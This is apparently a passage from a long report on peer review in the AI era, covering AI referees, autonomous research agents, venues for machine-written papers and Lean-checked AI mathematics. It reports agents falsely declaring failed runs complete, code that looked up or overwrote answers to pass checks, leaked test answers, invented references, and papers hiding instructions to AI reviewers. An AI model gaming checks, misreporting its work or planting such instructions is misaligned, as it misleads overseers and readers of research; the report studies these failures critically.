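Baumann and colleagues defend holding AI reviewers to a higher standard against the objection that this is unfair because human refereeing is also inconsistent and biased. They argue that human errors are scattered and partly cancel out when several people read a paper, while AI reviewers share many of theirs. A trick that works on a widely used model could therefore work across a whole conference, whereas one that works on a human referee may fail on the next. This is a good argument against replacing a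 panel with copies of one system, but a weaker one against adding a single AI review, as AAAI did. Human panels can also fail together, as the rings of colluding referees at Hindawi showed.

Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve writing, but object to automatic rewriting that no author checks. Even when such rewriting does no harm to an individual paper, it could push authors towards the style that AI reviewers reward. In their experiment, the rewritten papers were 6.5 per cent more similar to one another than the originals were.

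A third objection is that AI will improve, and it already has since these experiments, whose most recent model was GPT-5.4. King and Worthington's results with later models suggest that incorrect claims are becoming a smaller problem, although the wide disagreement over scores in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* persisted into November 2026. Better models would not settle who should have the power to judge research, which was also the issue in the American dispute over grants in 1975. But Baumann and colleagues' two conditions are measurable, so a conference could test each new system against them, whereas journals made human refereeing a requirement without comparable tests.

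The last objection is that nobody can enforce a ban, as ICML's experience suggests. Baumann and colleagues reply that they are not asking for one: they accept tools that help referees and want conferences to test them first, but they oppose leaving the judgment to AI. They also cite a survey in which 56 per cent of ICLR 2025 referees did not support official AI reviews. That result is compatible with the favourable AAAI survey, since people can find an AI review useful without wanting it to count.

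### Helping the referee

ICLR had tested the more limited role in 2025, in a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews. An AI system commented on referees' drafts, and the referees could revise them or ignore the advice. According to Kim, Deng and colleagues, 27 per cent of those who received feedback revised their reviews. Revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which were which found them more informative. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later surveyed and interviewed participating referees, who saw gains in efficiency but worried about fairness and accountability. The trial shows that AI feedback can improve the text of some human reviews, but not that it led to better decisions.

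Evidence on how AI-assisted reviews affect decisions is inconsistent. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) studied reviews from ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted referee and an unassisted one gave the same paper different scores, the assisted score was higher in 53.4 per cent of cases. AI-assisted reviews also appeared to affect acceptance. However, referees chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more generous anyway.

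ICML's 2026 experiment avoided this problem by assigning rules at random. Under its permissive rule, referees could use AI to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers moved 1,686 to referees who had to work without AI and left 15,191 under the permissive rule. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the first group and 26.5 per cent of the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of six.

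The experiment measured the effect of the rules rather than of AI use, because many referees broke whichever rule they were given. Under the permissive rule, 36.5 per cent of survey respondents admitted using AI in a forbidden way, such as asking it for a paper's weaknesses. In a separate comparison of 940 papers that had referees under each rule, Pangram classified 48.2 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35.4 per cent under the permissive rule. The choice of rule therefore changed the apparent authorship of about 13 reviews in 100. The data rule out an average effect on scores of more than about 0.07 points, but if the whole effect fell on those 13 reviews, it could still be about half a point each. ICML's choice between these two rules made little difference to its decisions, but the experiment cannot show that AI had no influence on referees who relied on it.

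NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to observe AI use more directly. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer referees to one of three conditions: no AI help, free conversation with a model, or conversation with more structured guidance. The model runs inside the conference's reviewing website, which records everything a referee asks. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The experiment includes only papers whose authors agreed to take part. NeurIPS had apparently published no results by early December 2026.

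The records should let the organisers tell whether reviewers used AI to polish their writing or to make judgments for them, which ICML had to infer from a survey and a detector. An area chair's opinion of a review still measures satisfaction, and a longer review may earn a better rating without being more accurate. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, is running a different test in 2026. It shows authors an AI review only after they have answered the human ones, then asks them how accurate and relevant it was. The AI review does not affect the decision.

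## Venues for research done by machines, 2024 to 2026

While conferences tested AI as a referee, other groups built systems to do research and write papers. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university researchers released the AI Scientist, an early autonomous research system, meaning one that goes from question to finished paper with little or no human direction. It generated ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran code to test them, drafted a paper and scored the draft with a built-in AI reviewer.

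In an outside evaluation by Beel and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, coding errors ruined five of the system's twelve experiments. The system wrote papers on the other seven, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. It also presented established techniques as new.

### One paper in a workshop

Sakana then built a second version that no longer needed code templates written by people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists it among the few systems whose work has gone through double-blind human review. Sakana's staff chose three of its manuscripts from a larger batch and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. The referees knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be machine-generated, but not which ones.

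By Sakana's account, one of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, high enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as agreed in advance, because researchers had not yet decided whether machine-generated papers belonged in the same venues as human work.

Workshops are small meetings attached to conferences, and they are much easier to get into. Sakana put typical acceptance rates at 60 to 70 per cent for workshops and 20 to 30 per cent for the main conference, and judged that none of its three papers met the main conference's standard. This workshop also invited negative results, and the accepted paper described a training method that had not helped. Acceptance therefore meant that a few referees thought a short paper was worth discussing. This was a modest editorial endorsement and provided little technical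 validation, since workshop referees do not normally rerun experiments. One acceptance among three hand-picked papers is also weak evidence of the quality of the system's typical paper.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, concludes from the result that plausible papers have become so easy to produce that checking is now the bottleneck. Many people instead read the result as a milestone in what AI can do, but the workshop supports Ma's reading at least as well, because no one could tell from the referees' scores whether the experiments were sound.

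### Later systems and the files behind their papers

Developers have since made stronger claims. Intology, another company, reported in 2025 that a paper by its system Zochi had passed review for the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. *ScientistTwo* (2026) claims that its system's manuscripts meet the acceptance threshold of top AI conferences, although not the level of the papers those conferences highlight. Its evaluation relied at least partly on an online AI reviewer developed at Stanford, whose approval is not equivalent to acceptance by a conference. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested the Stanford reviewer on other machine-made papers and concluded that it should not be trusted on its own. Reviewers found problems when they could also examine the files behind a paper.

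Liu and colleagues also cite an audit of two research systems that measured how much those files help. An auditor correctly judged whether the research was flawed 53.7 per cent of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5 per cent of the time with the code and other records of the work as well. The faults included choosing favourable benchmarks after seeing the results and letting test answers leak into the training data, and a paper can be clear and consistent despite either one.

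Recent systems still have these problems. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a study in which the university and American national laboratories examined 135 AI-generated papers. Only 21 papers had no integrity defects, and none met all the criteria scientists had set. Three of the nine agents (AI systems that can carry out long tasks with tools) produced at least one paper that passed the integrity review.

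The agents' own reports of success are also unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests of ten models in one agent program, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. It also cites a study in which ten of 37 machine-generated manuscripts passed an automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in some of those that passed.

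### A conference that required AI authors

Machine-generated research is hard to study in ordinary journals, because they do not allow AI systems as authors, and researchers often hide how they used AI. Five researchers, most of them at Stanford University, therefore organised Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, and people could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report on the conference in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

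The Agents4Science conference received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored each of the other 253 from one to six. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. After considering both sets of reviews, the organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19 per cent of the complete submissions. According to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the whole process was to take 20 days, far less than NeurIPS takes.

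All three AI reviewers had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on past ICLR papers to match human scores. They still disagreed widely:

| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The reviewers agreed somewhat about which papers were better (the correlation between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.48) but much less about how good each paper was. Averaging the scores gave Gemini, the generous reviewer, a lot of influence. A paper that Gemini scored six needed only a three from each of the other two reviewers to reach a human expert. In one review, Gemini called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert thought the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable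 ones.

The experts also found papers that were technically correct but uncreative, which is a fault in importance rather than validity. In other cases they agreed with the AI reviewers, for instance that a transport study was limited by its simplified assumptions. But the experts saw only papers that had already scored well, so nobody knows how many good papers were among the 174 that the AI reviewers eliminated. A better test would also have sent the experts a random sample of those.

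The organisers also searched the web for every reference. They found no suspect references in 111 papers (about 44 per cent) and at least one in each of the others. A failed search does not prove that a reference is false, but several authors separately complained of invented references. Two papers contained hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

Authors had to estimate how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. In 23.3 per cent of submissions, they credited AI with at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage. Among accepted papers the share was 14.9 per cent, which suggests that human guidance helped. The evidence is weak because only about seven accepted papers were in this group and the authors made the estimates themselves.

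Accepted papers also leave out the attempts that failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account by one group of participants, describes four research ideas that the group gave to its agents. Three failed during the work, and Agents4Science published the fourth.

### Nine hundred and thirty-six agents

A much larger experiment, published in November 2026 as *A Society of AI Scientists*, recorded nearly everything. Samuel Schmidgall and Rehaan Ahmad, both of the research-sharing company alphaXiv, led the study with collaborators at MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. It developed an idea Schmidgall had worked on in 2025, when he and Michael Moor built a shared preprint server for AI agents (*AgentRxiv*).

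*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment that grew from one laboratory to five and then 35. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents produced 936 studies, each with its code and data. People provided the computers, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix it or edit the papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. In most studies, agents trained or examined language models small enough for other agents to rerun the experiments.

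The agents posted their studies to a shared server and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. When agents recalculated headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Papers in human journals are rarely this easy to check. Bichler and Gopal classify the server as a validation platform because it checks papers without making an accountable judgment of their importance.

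The ledger certifies that a number in the paper matches the code's output, but it can't show that the code measured the right thing. One agent reported an accuracy of 91.7 per cent, which would have matched the number in its output file, but the model had access to some of the answers. Without them, accuracy fell to 64.6 per cent, which was no longer statistically significant.

The agents were also better at producing numbers than at interpreting them. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent treated this as proof that no effect existed. This is a basic statistical mistake, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Some agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

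Other habits were encouraging. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly withdrew or amended a claim before their studies came out. Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once the experiment gave both the same credit. Only 22.6 per cent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

### Rigour and novelty

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts without the authors' names and rated each on a ten-point scale.

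| Criterion | Agents' average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents had produced more rigorous research than humans. They had on average, but their lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The result is therefore better evidence for the first laboratory's procedure than for AI agents in general, and human researchers might also score higher if they followed it.

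The choice of raters weakens the comparison further. Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 AI judges that read only text, and every one failed a simple check involving text with its words scrambled. The two Gemini raters also read only text. They may recognise careful wording and full descriptions of methods without being able to tell whether an experiment was sound.

A separate comparison found a much wider gap in novelty. It covered work on continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, which aims to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, 90 per cent introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with only 20 per cent of the agents' 125 studies. A solution that beat the best existing one appeared in 76 per cent of the human papers and 11 per cent of the agents' studies. The agents mostly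 diagnosed problems in test settings they had built themselves.

This comparison is unfair to the agents, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies that way. That difference may partly explain why the gap against ordinary preprints was only 0.39 points, although AI raters may also be bad at judging novelty. The two comparisons at least point in the same direction, and several authors at Agents4Science had complained that their models lacked creativity.

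### A journal edited by agents

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded the *Journal of Agent Research*. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text of a paper. When the experiment tested them on 16 flawed drafts and the corrected versions, they caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones.

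The first figure, 69 per cent, is a little higher than the AAAI-26 system's rate for planted faults. But a reader sees only accepted papers, so it also matters how many sound papers the referees let through. If a journal accepted every draft to which the referees did not object, it would accept five flawed drafts and six corrected ones out of these 32. Of its accepted papers, 45 per cent would be flawed, compared with an expected 50 per cent if it chose drafts at random.

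More generally, if a share *f* of submissions is flawed, the flawed share of accepted papers is:

flawed share = (*f* × 5/16) ÷ (*f* × 5/16 + (1 − *f*) × 6/16) = 5*f* ÷ (6 − *f*)

The last column of the table imagines referees who catch just as many flaws but object to only two of the 16 corrected drafts.

| Flawed share of submissions | Flawed share of accepted papers | With two false objections instead of ten |
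|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 8% |
| 50% | 45% | 26% |
| 80% | 77% | 59% |

At the measured rates, a reader can learn almost nothing from acceptance. With so few drafts, the difference between 11 and ten could easily be chance, and the true rates might be further apart. The repeated objections were also not entirely mistaken, because many corrected drafts openly admitted the limitation that the referees objected to. The journal's agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An author would then gain almost nothing in review by being honest, and the same bad incentive discourages people from disclosing their use of AI.

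Checking the code worked much better. When an outage stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that leaked answers explained its 91.7 per cent accuracy, and withdrew the paper.

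A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees therefore helped identify what to check, even though their verdicts were not useful. This method suits research that is entirely code and data. A biology journal could rerun an author's analysis this way, but not the animal experiment that produced the data.

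### Whether machines need their own venues

Several other venues for machine-made research have opened, with very different rules. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam started in November 2026. AI agents write, review and revise the papers, and software enforces the rules. An agent earns the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor finds adequate. Where possible, each panel of referees uses models from different families, which should make the referees less likely to miss the same errors. GenRxiv, a preprint archive, accepts only human authors, who must promise that they have checked the work but are not asked what the AI did.

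The strongest argument for separate venues is that authors have little reason to lie about using AI in them. Authors in ordinary journals almost never disclose AI writing, whereas every complete submission to Agents4Science described AI's role at each stage. Separate venues also preserve failures and rejected work. The agents' full archive is public, including its reviews and chat logs, so researchers can study machines' failures as well as their successes. GenRxiv gives up part of this advantage by not asking for details.

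The data are still not typical of AI use in science. People who volunteer for such a venue are probably more open about using AI, and more interested in it, than those who send undisclosed machine-written papers to ordinary journals. About 64 per cent of submissions to Agents4Science were about AI. A paper mill's customers want a publication that their university will count, so a separate archive is unlikely to attract their papers or reduce the work they create for arXiv's moderators.

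Few people may read what these venues publish. There are no good figures on human readers, but even the 936 agents seem to have built little on one another's work, since their chains of citations were no longer than chance would predict. The biochemists' preprint exchange of the 1960s also worked outside the journals, but most of its first group's memos later appeared in a journal. Machine-made papers have no such established route into journals. If an agent finds something important, a person can verify it and publish it with a disclosure, as happened with the spanning-tree paper.

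Separate venues could also make academic credit easy to earn. MoltJournal's rule resembles the machine-learning conferences' practice of recruiting authors as referees, but it limits people more than agents. If reviews cost as little as they did at the *Journal of Agent Research*, an agent could write three for about 11 cents, so the rule would limit submissions only if the editor rejected poor reviews. Agents4Science had a 19 per cent acceptance rate, similar to a leading conference's, but its submissions were much weaker. A human co-author could list the paper on a CV without explaining this difference. A hiring committee would learn more from the reviews and the authors' disclosures, which the conference put online.

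## Proofs checked by computer, 1976 to 2026

At the *Journal of Agent Research*, running programs on authors' data revealed more than referees found by only reading the papers. Mathematicians had faced the same difficulty half a century earlier, when they first received proofs too long for anyone to check by reading.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois made it the first major theorem to be proved with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They drew up a list of more than a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. They then used a computer to show that, whichever arrangement the map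 contained, there would be a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicts the choice of the smallest such map, so no map needs five colours.

The computer's part of Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four color theorem took over a thousand hours. Nobody could repeat it by hand, so other researchers could only test it with programs of their own. Some mathematicians did not accept the result. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and check it, and that this one was not. Most mathematicians came to accept the proof over the years. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, including the steps Appel and Haken had left to their program.

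### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson proved Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no way of packing equal balls fills more than about 74 per cent of space. Oranges stacked in a pyramid reach this density. The proof had about 250 pages of text and relied on a large amount of computer code and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years the panel reported that it was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) quotes an account of the review that describes "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness" of the approach. The proof appeared in full only in 2006, without complete certification from the referees.

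The editors of the *Annals* also issued a statement on computer-assisted proofs, which *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) cites. Referees would check the human argument as usual. For the computer part, the journal would examine how the authors had guarded against errors, without promising to check the code line by line. Most acceptances are less open about what the referees checked.

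Hales wanted more certainty than the referees' 99 per cent, so in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to verify the whole proof formally. While that work was under way, *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) listed errors in the published original, none of which overturned the result. Flyspeck finished in August 2014. A computer can now re-check the main argument in about five hours, although the inequalities it depends on took roughly 5,000 processor-hours. The referees had spent four years reaching 99 per cent certainty, and Flyspeck took another eleven. With that much work required, formal verification was never going to become a routine part of refereeing.

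### What Lean checks

AI systems have since made formal proofs far easier to write. Most of these systems use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes a precise statement of the theorem and a proof, and other programs help find and fill in the steps. These programs can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because Lean does not depend on them being correct. Lean turns the result into a fully detailed proof and passes it to a small program called the kernel, which checks every step against a short list of logical rules. Readers therefore need to trust the kernel but not the AI that wrote the proof. Anyone who doubts the kernel can check the proof with a second, independently written one.

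Lean also lets authors leave gaps. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add an assumption, so a reader has to confirm that no gaps remain and check what the proof assumes. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal proof of 14,831 lines that assumes two older theorems. The researchers compared the wording of both with the published sources by hand.

The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what the paper says. Suppose an author wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. Two candidate statements look almost the same:

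- For every number *N* there is a larger number *p* such that *p* is prime and *p* + 2 is prime.
- For every number *N* there is a larger number *p* such that, if *p* is prime, then *p* + 2 is prime.

The first is the intended theorem. The second is trivially true because *p* can be any large even number. Such a number is not prime, so the condition is false and the whole statement counts as true. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines that has nothing to do with twin primes.

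Definitions can mislead in the same way. Every operation in Lean has to return an answer, so its standard library defines division by zero as zero and, for the counting numbers, 3 − 5 as 0. A statement that uses either operation may look right but mean something else.

Comparing statements is still much less work than refereeing. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, the formal files listed twelve main theorems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader therefore had twelve statements to compare instead of 249 pages to read. The amount of work varies with the subject. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the library's existing definition of the function. They see little room for error in that statement.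 A statement about four-dimensional spaces depends on a much longer chain of definitions, which a topologist has to go through.

Lean also does not assess whether a theorem matters or whether anyone can learn from its proof. It provides unusually strong technical validation but no editorial endorsement.

### Four AI results of 2026

Mathematicians checked the best-known AI results of 2026 in quite different ways.

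| Result | What it settled | How people know it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | A 1946 conjecture about points in the plane is false | Nine outside mathematicians rewrote the proof; Lean versions followed |
| Jacobian counterexample, July | A conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions | Direct calculation |
| Local smoothing, October | A 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus is true | Lean |
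| Exotic four-dimensional spheres, December | The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | Lean, for one such sphere |

Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

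Besides confirming the argument, the nine outsiders gave a shorter and somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). At one point the model had used many prime numbers where one is enough, and the nine called its argument there "unnecessarily subtle". They also traced its main ideas to earlier papers, and each wrote a signed comment. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and gave "a moderated yes". Their remarks are close to the published commentary that William Whewell wanted from the Royal Society's referees in 1831.

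A Lean check would have produced none of that, but few results will attract nine leading experts. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, and finding nine expert readers for each would have meant finding more than 3,300.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a formula built from its rates of change. In this example the determinant equals 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes the first. The conjecture said that whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero, some polynomial map will undo the original. People found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn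 up in a brute-force search. The result hardly needs an institution to certify it, because readers can multiply out the determinant to see that it is a nonzero constant, then substitute two different points to confirm that the map sends them to the same place and so cannot be undone.

Proofs of general statements have no such shortcut. OpenAI's 2026 post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that a model proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and that a Lean version existed the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October. Formal verification took a day, compared with eleven years for Kepler's conjecture, and was complete before any outside referee could have started reading.

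The December result concerns spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Proving that one exists requires ruling out every possible smooth match. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the lead paper and the Lean proof do this differently. The paper uses a quantity derived from Khovanov homology, a tool for studying knots, whereas the Lean proof counts solutions to certain equations from physics. Lean's check therefore establishes the theorem but does not cover the argument that most readers will see. The formal theorem also leaves out the companion papers' further results, including that there are infinitely many such spheres.

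Volunteers have begun doing the checks that Lean leaves to people. The first item in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) is whether the formal statement matches the conjecture without hidden assumptions. A journal could ask a referee to check this for any formally verified paper, and would get an answer much sooner than if the referee had to check the whole proof.

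### Objections to the way OpenAI released its results

Few of the mathematicians' complaints in 2026 were about correctness. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine who checked the unit distance proof, said that it did not credit very similar earlier ideas. She said this would be "professional malpractice" in a person who knew of those ideas. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* summarises the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a 2025 workshop and raised similar worries about attribution and reliability.

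The August results made the dispute worse. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI had also said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University told Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that the proof about packing balls in high dimensions presented an argument from Miller's 2016 paper as its own. Another result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI corrected its announcement.

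All ten results had Lean proofs, but these could not have prevented the complaint, because Lean's kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, not who thought of it first. Referees who know the literature have traditionally caught missing citations, and OpenAI had published without using referees.

In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Within days, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) explained that the medallists had felt too rushed to consult more widely. They objected that companies rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. By 18 September,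 more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration.

The declaration drew several replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that standards of proof have always changed. Nguyen's examples included computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Pachter, in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), accepted the criticism of the companies but thought that mathematicians themselves had neglected students and ideas.

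Nguyen's comparison is fair on length. But each part of the classification once had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it, and some AI proofs may have no such person. The loss that concerned the declaration's signatories is real, even though Lean can show that such proofs are correct.

OpenAI also asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with nine unpaid members, including Wood. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stressed that the members had signed nothing that limited their public statements, apart from ordinary confidentiality. The group surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models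 that outsiders cannot use. In case companies continue, it also advises that a mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. AGMAI set out separate rules on 29 September for results that nobody yet understands.

A week later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems and said that it had drawn on this advice.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
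|---|---|
| An archive that no AI company controls | The company's own GitHub repository, while it looks at alternatives |
| Prompts and summarised reasoning for every result | Provided for ten results |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the problems |
| Time and cost of each result | An average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | 372 solved or partly solved out of about 4,000 |
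| Money for human understanding, with decisions left to existing non-profit bodies | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The figures for the release come from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and from Leech and colleagues. The count of failures is one of the more useful disclosures, because a list of successes alone would suggest that the model solves almost anything. The model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced 45 per cent.

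About 216 of the 372 problems had no complete Lean proof, so someone still had to read those papers. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some papers depend on others in the same release. For example, the proof that no method can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other papers, so checking it by hand means reading all three.

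Complaints about secrecy continued into November, when the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) described a lack of transparency as "still causing problems". Thirty-two mathematicians had met at Harvard in October to discuss how the field should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that experts in each subject guide the building of the libraries of definitions. This seems the right division of labour, because a wrong definition in a shared library could affect every theorem that uses it, and the kernel would not detect the error.

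### Re-running code and data in other fields

The closest equivalent to Lean in the other sciences is a program that runs an author's code on the author's data and compares the output with the paper. Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen tried this on a large scale in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2024). They collected 27,271 notebooks (files that hold code together with its results) linked to biomedical papers and could install the required software for 10,388 of them. Only 1,203 of these ran without an error, and 879, or 8.5 per cent of the 10,388, gave the same results as before.

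Most of the failures have little to do with the science. A notebook may stop running because a data file is missing or a software package has changed since the author used it. The 936 AI agents had to trace their reported numbers to output files, and their findings held up far better when other agents recalculated them. So a journal could probably raise the rate considerably by requiring authors to submit code that runs, and AI agents can now do much of the tedious repair work.

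Even a perfect score would mean less than it does in mathematics. A formal proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, but a data file is only a record of something that happened elsewhere. If a laboratory's scale reads 5 per cent too high, the code will reproduce the wrong weights exactly. If a survey reached only people who like answering surveys, re-running the analysis will repeat the bias. A computer that has only the author's files can check the account of an experiment but not the experiment itself, as was the case for Faraday when he refereed in 1831.

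Fraud is even harder to detect, because an author who invents 200 patients can also supply a tidy spreadsheet and a program that reproduces every figure in the paper. Invented data may even pass more easily than real data, which tend to have missing values, odd formats and corrections made by hand. A journal would need evidence from outside the submitted files, such as hospital records, instrument logs or a replication by a second laboratory.

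## Proposals for new certificates, 2023 to 2026

Readers normally see only that a journal accepted a paper, not whether it re-ran the code and reproduced the figures. Several groups have therefore proposed more specific certificates. Some would separate technical validation from editorial endorsement, and others would show how much of the research or reviewing a machine did. Researchers have tried only one of the main proposals on real manuscripts, and that trial used only human reviewers.

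### Grading papers against what a machine could have done

Lu and colleagues propose splitting a journal's decision into two layers. In the first, referees would check methods, evidence and statistics as usual, holding a paper to the same standard whether a person or a machine produced it. Clear writing and thorough citation would become minimum requirements, because an AI system can supply both. The journal would reject any paper that fails this review.

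In the second layer, referees ask whether the best available AI system could have produced the contribution from the literature that existed when the author submitted it. The answer determines a grade:

- *Grade A*: an AI system could have produced it.
- *Grade B*: a person had to supply judgment at some identifiable stage.
- *Grade C*: the work needed an idea that contradicted the field's consensus, which current systems cannot reliably reach.

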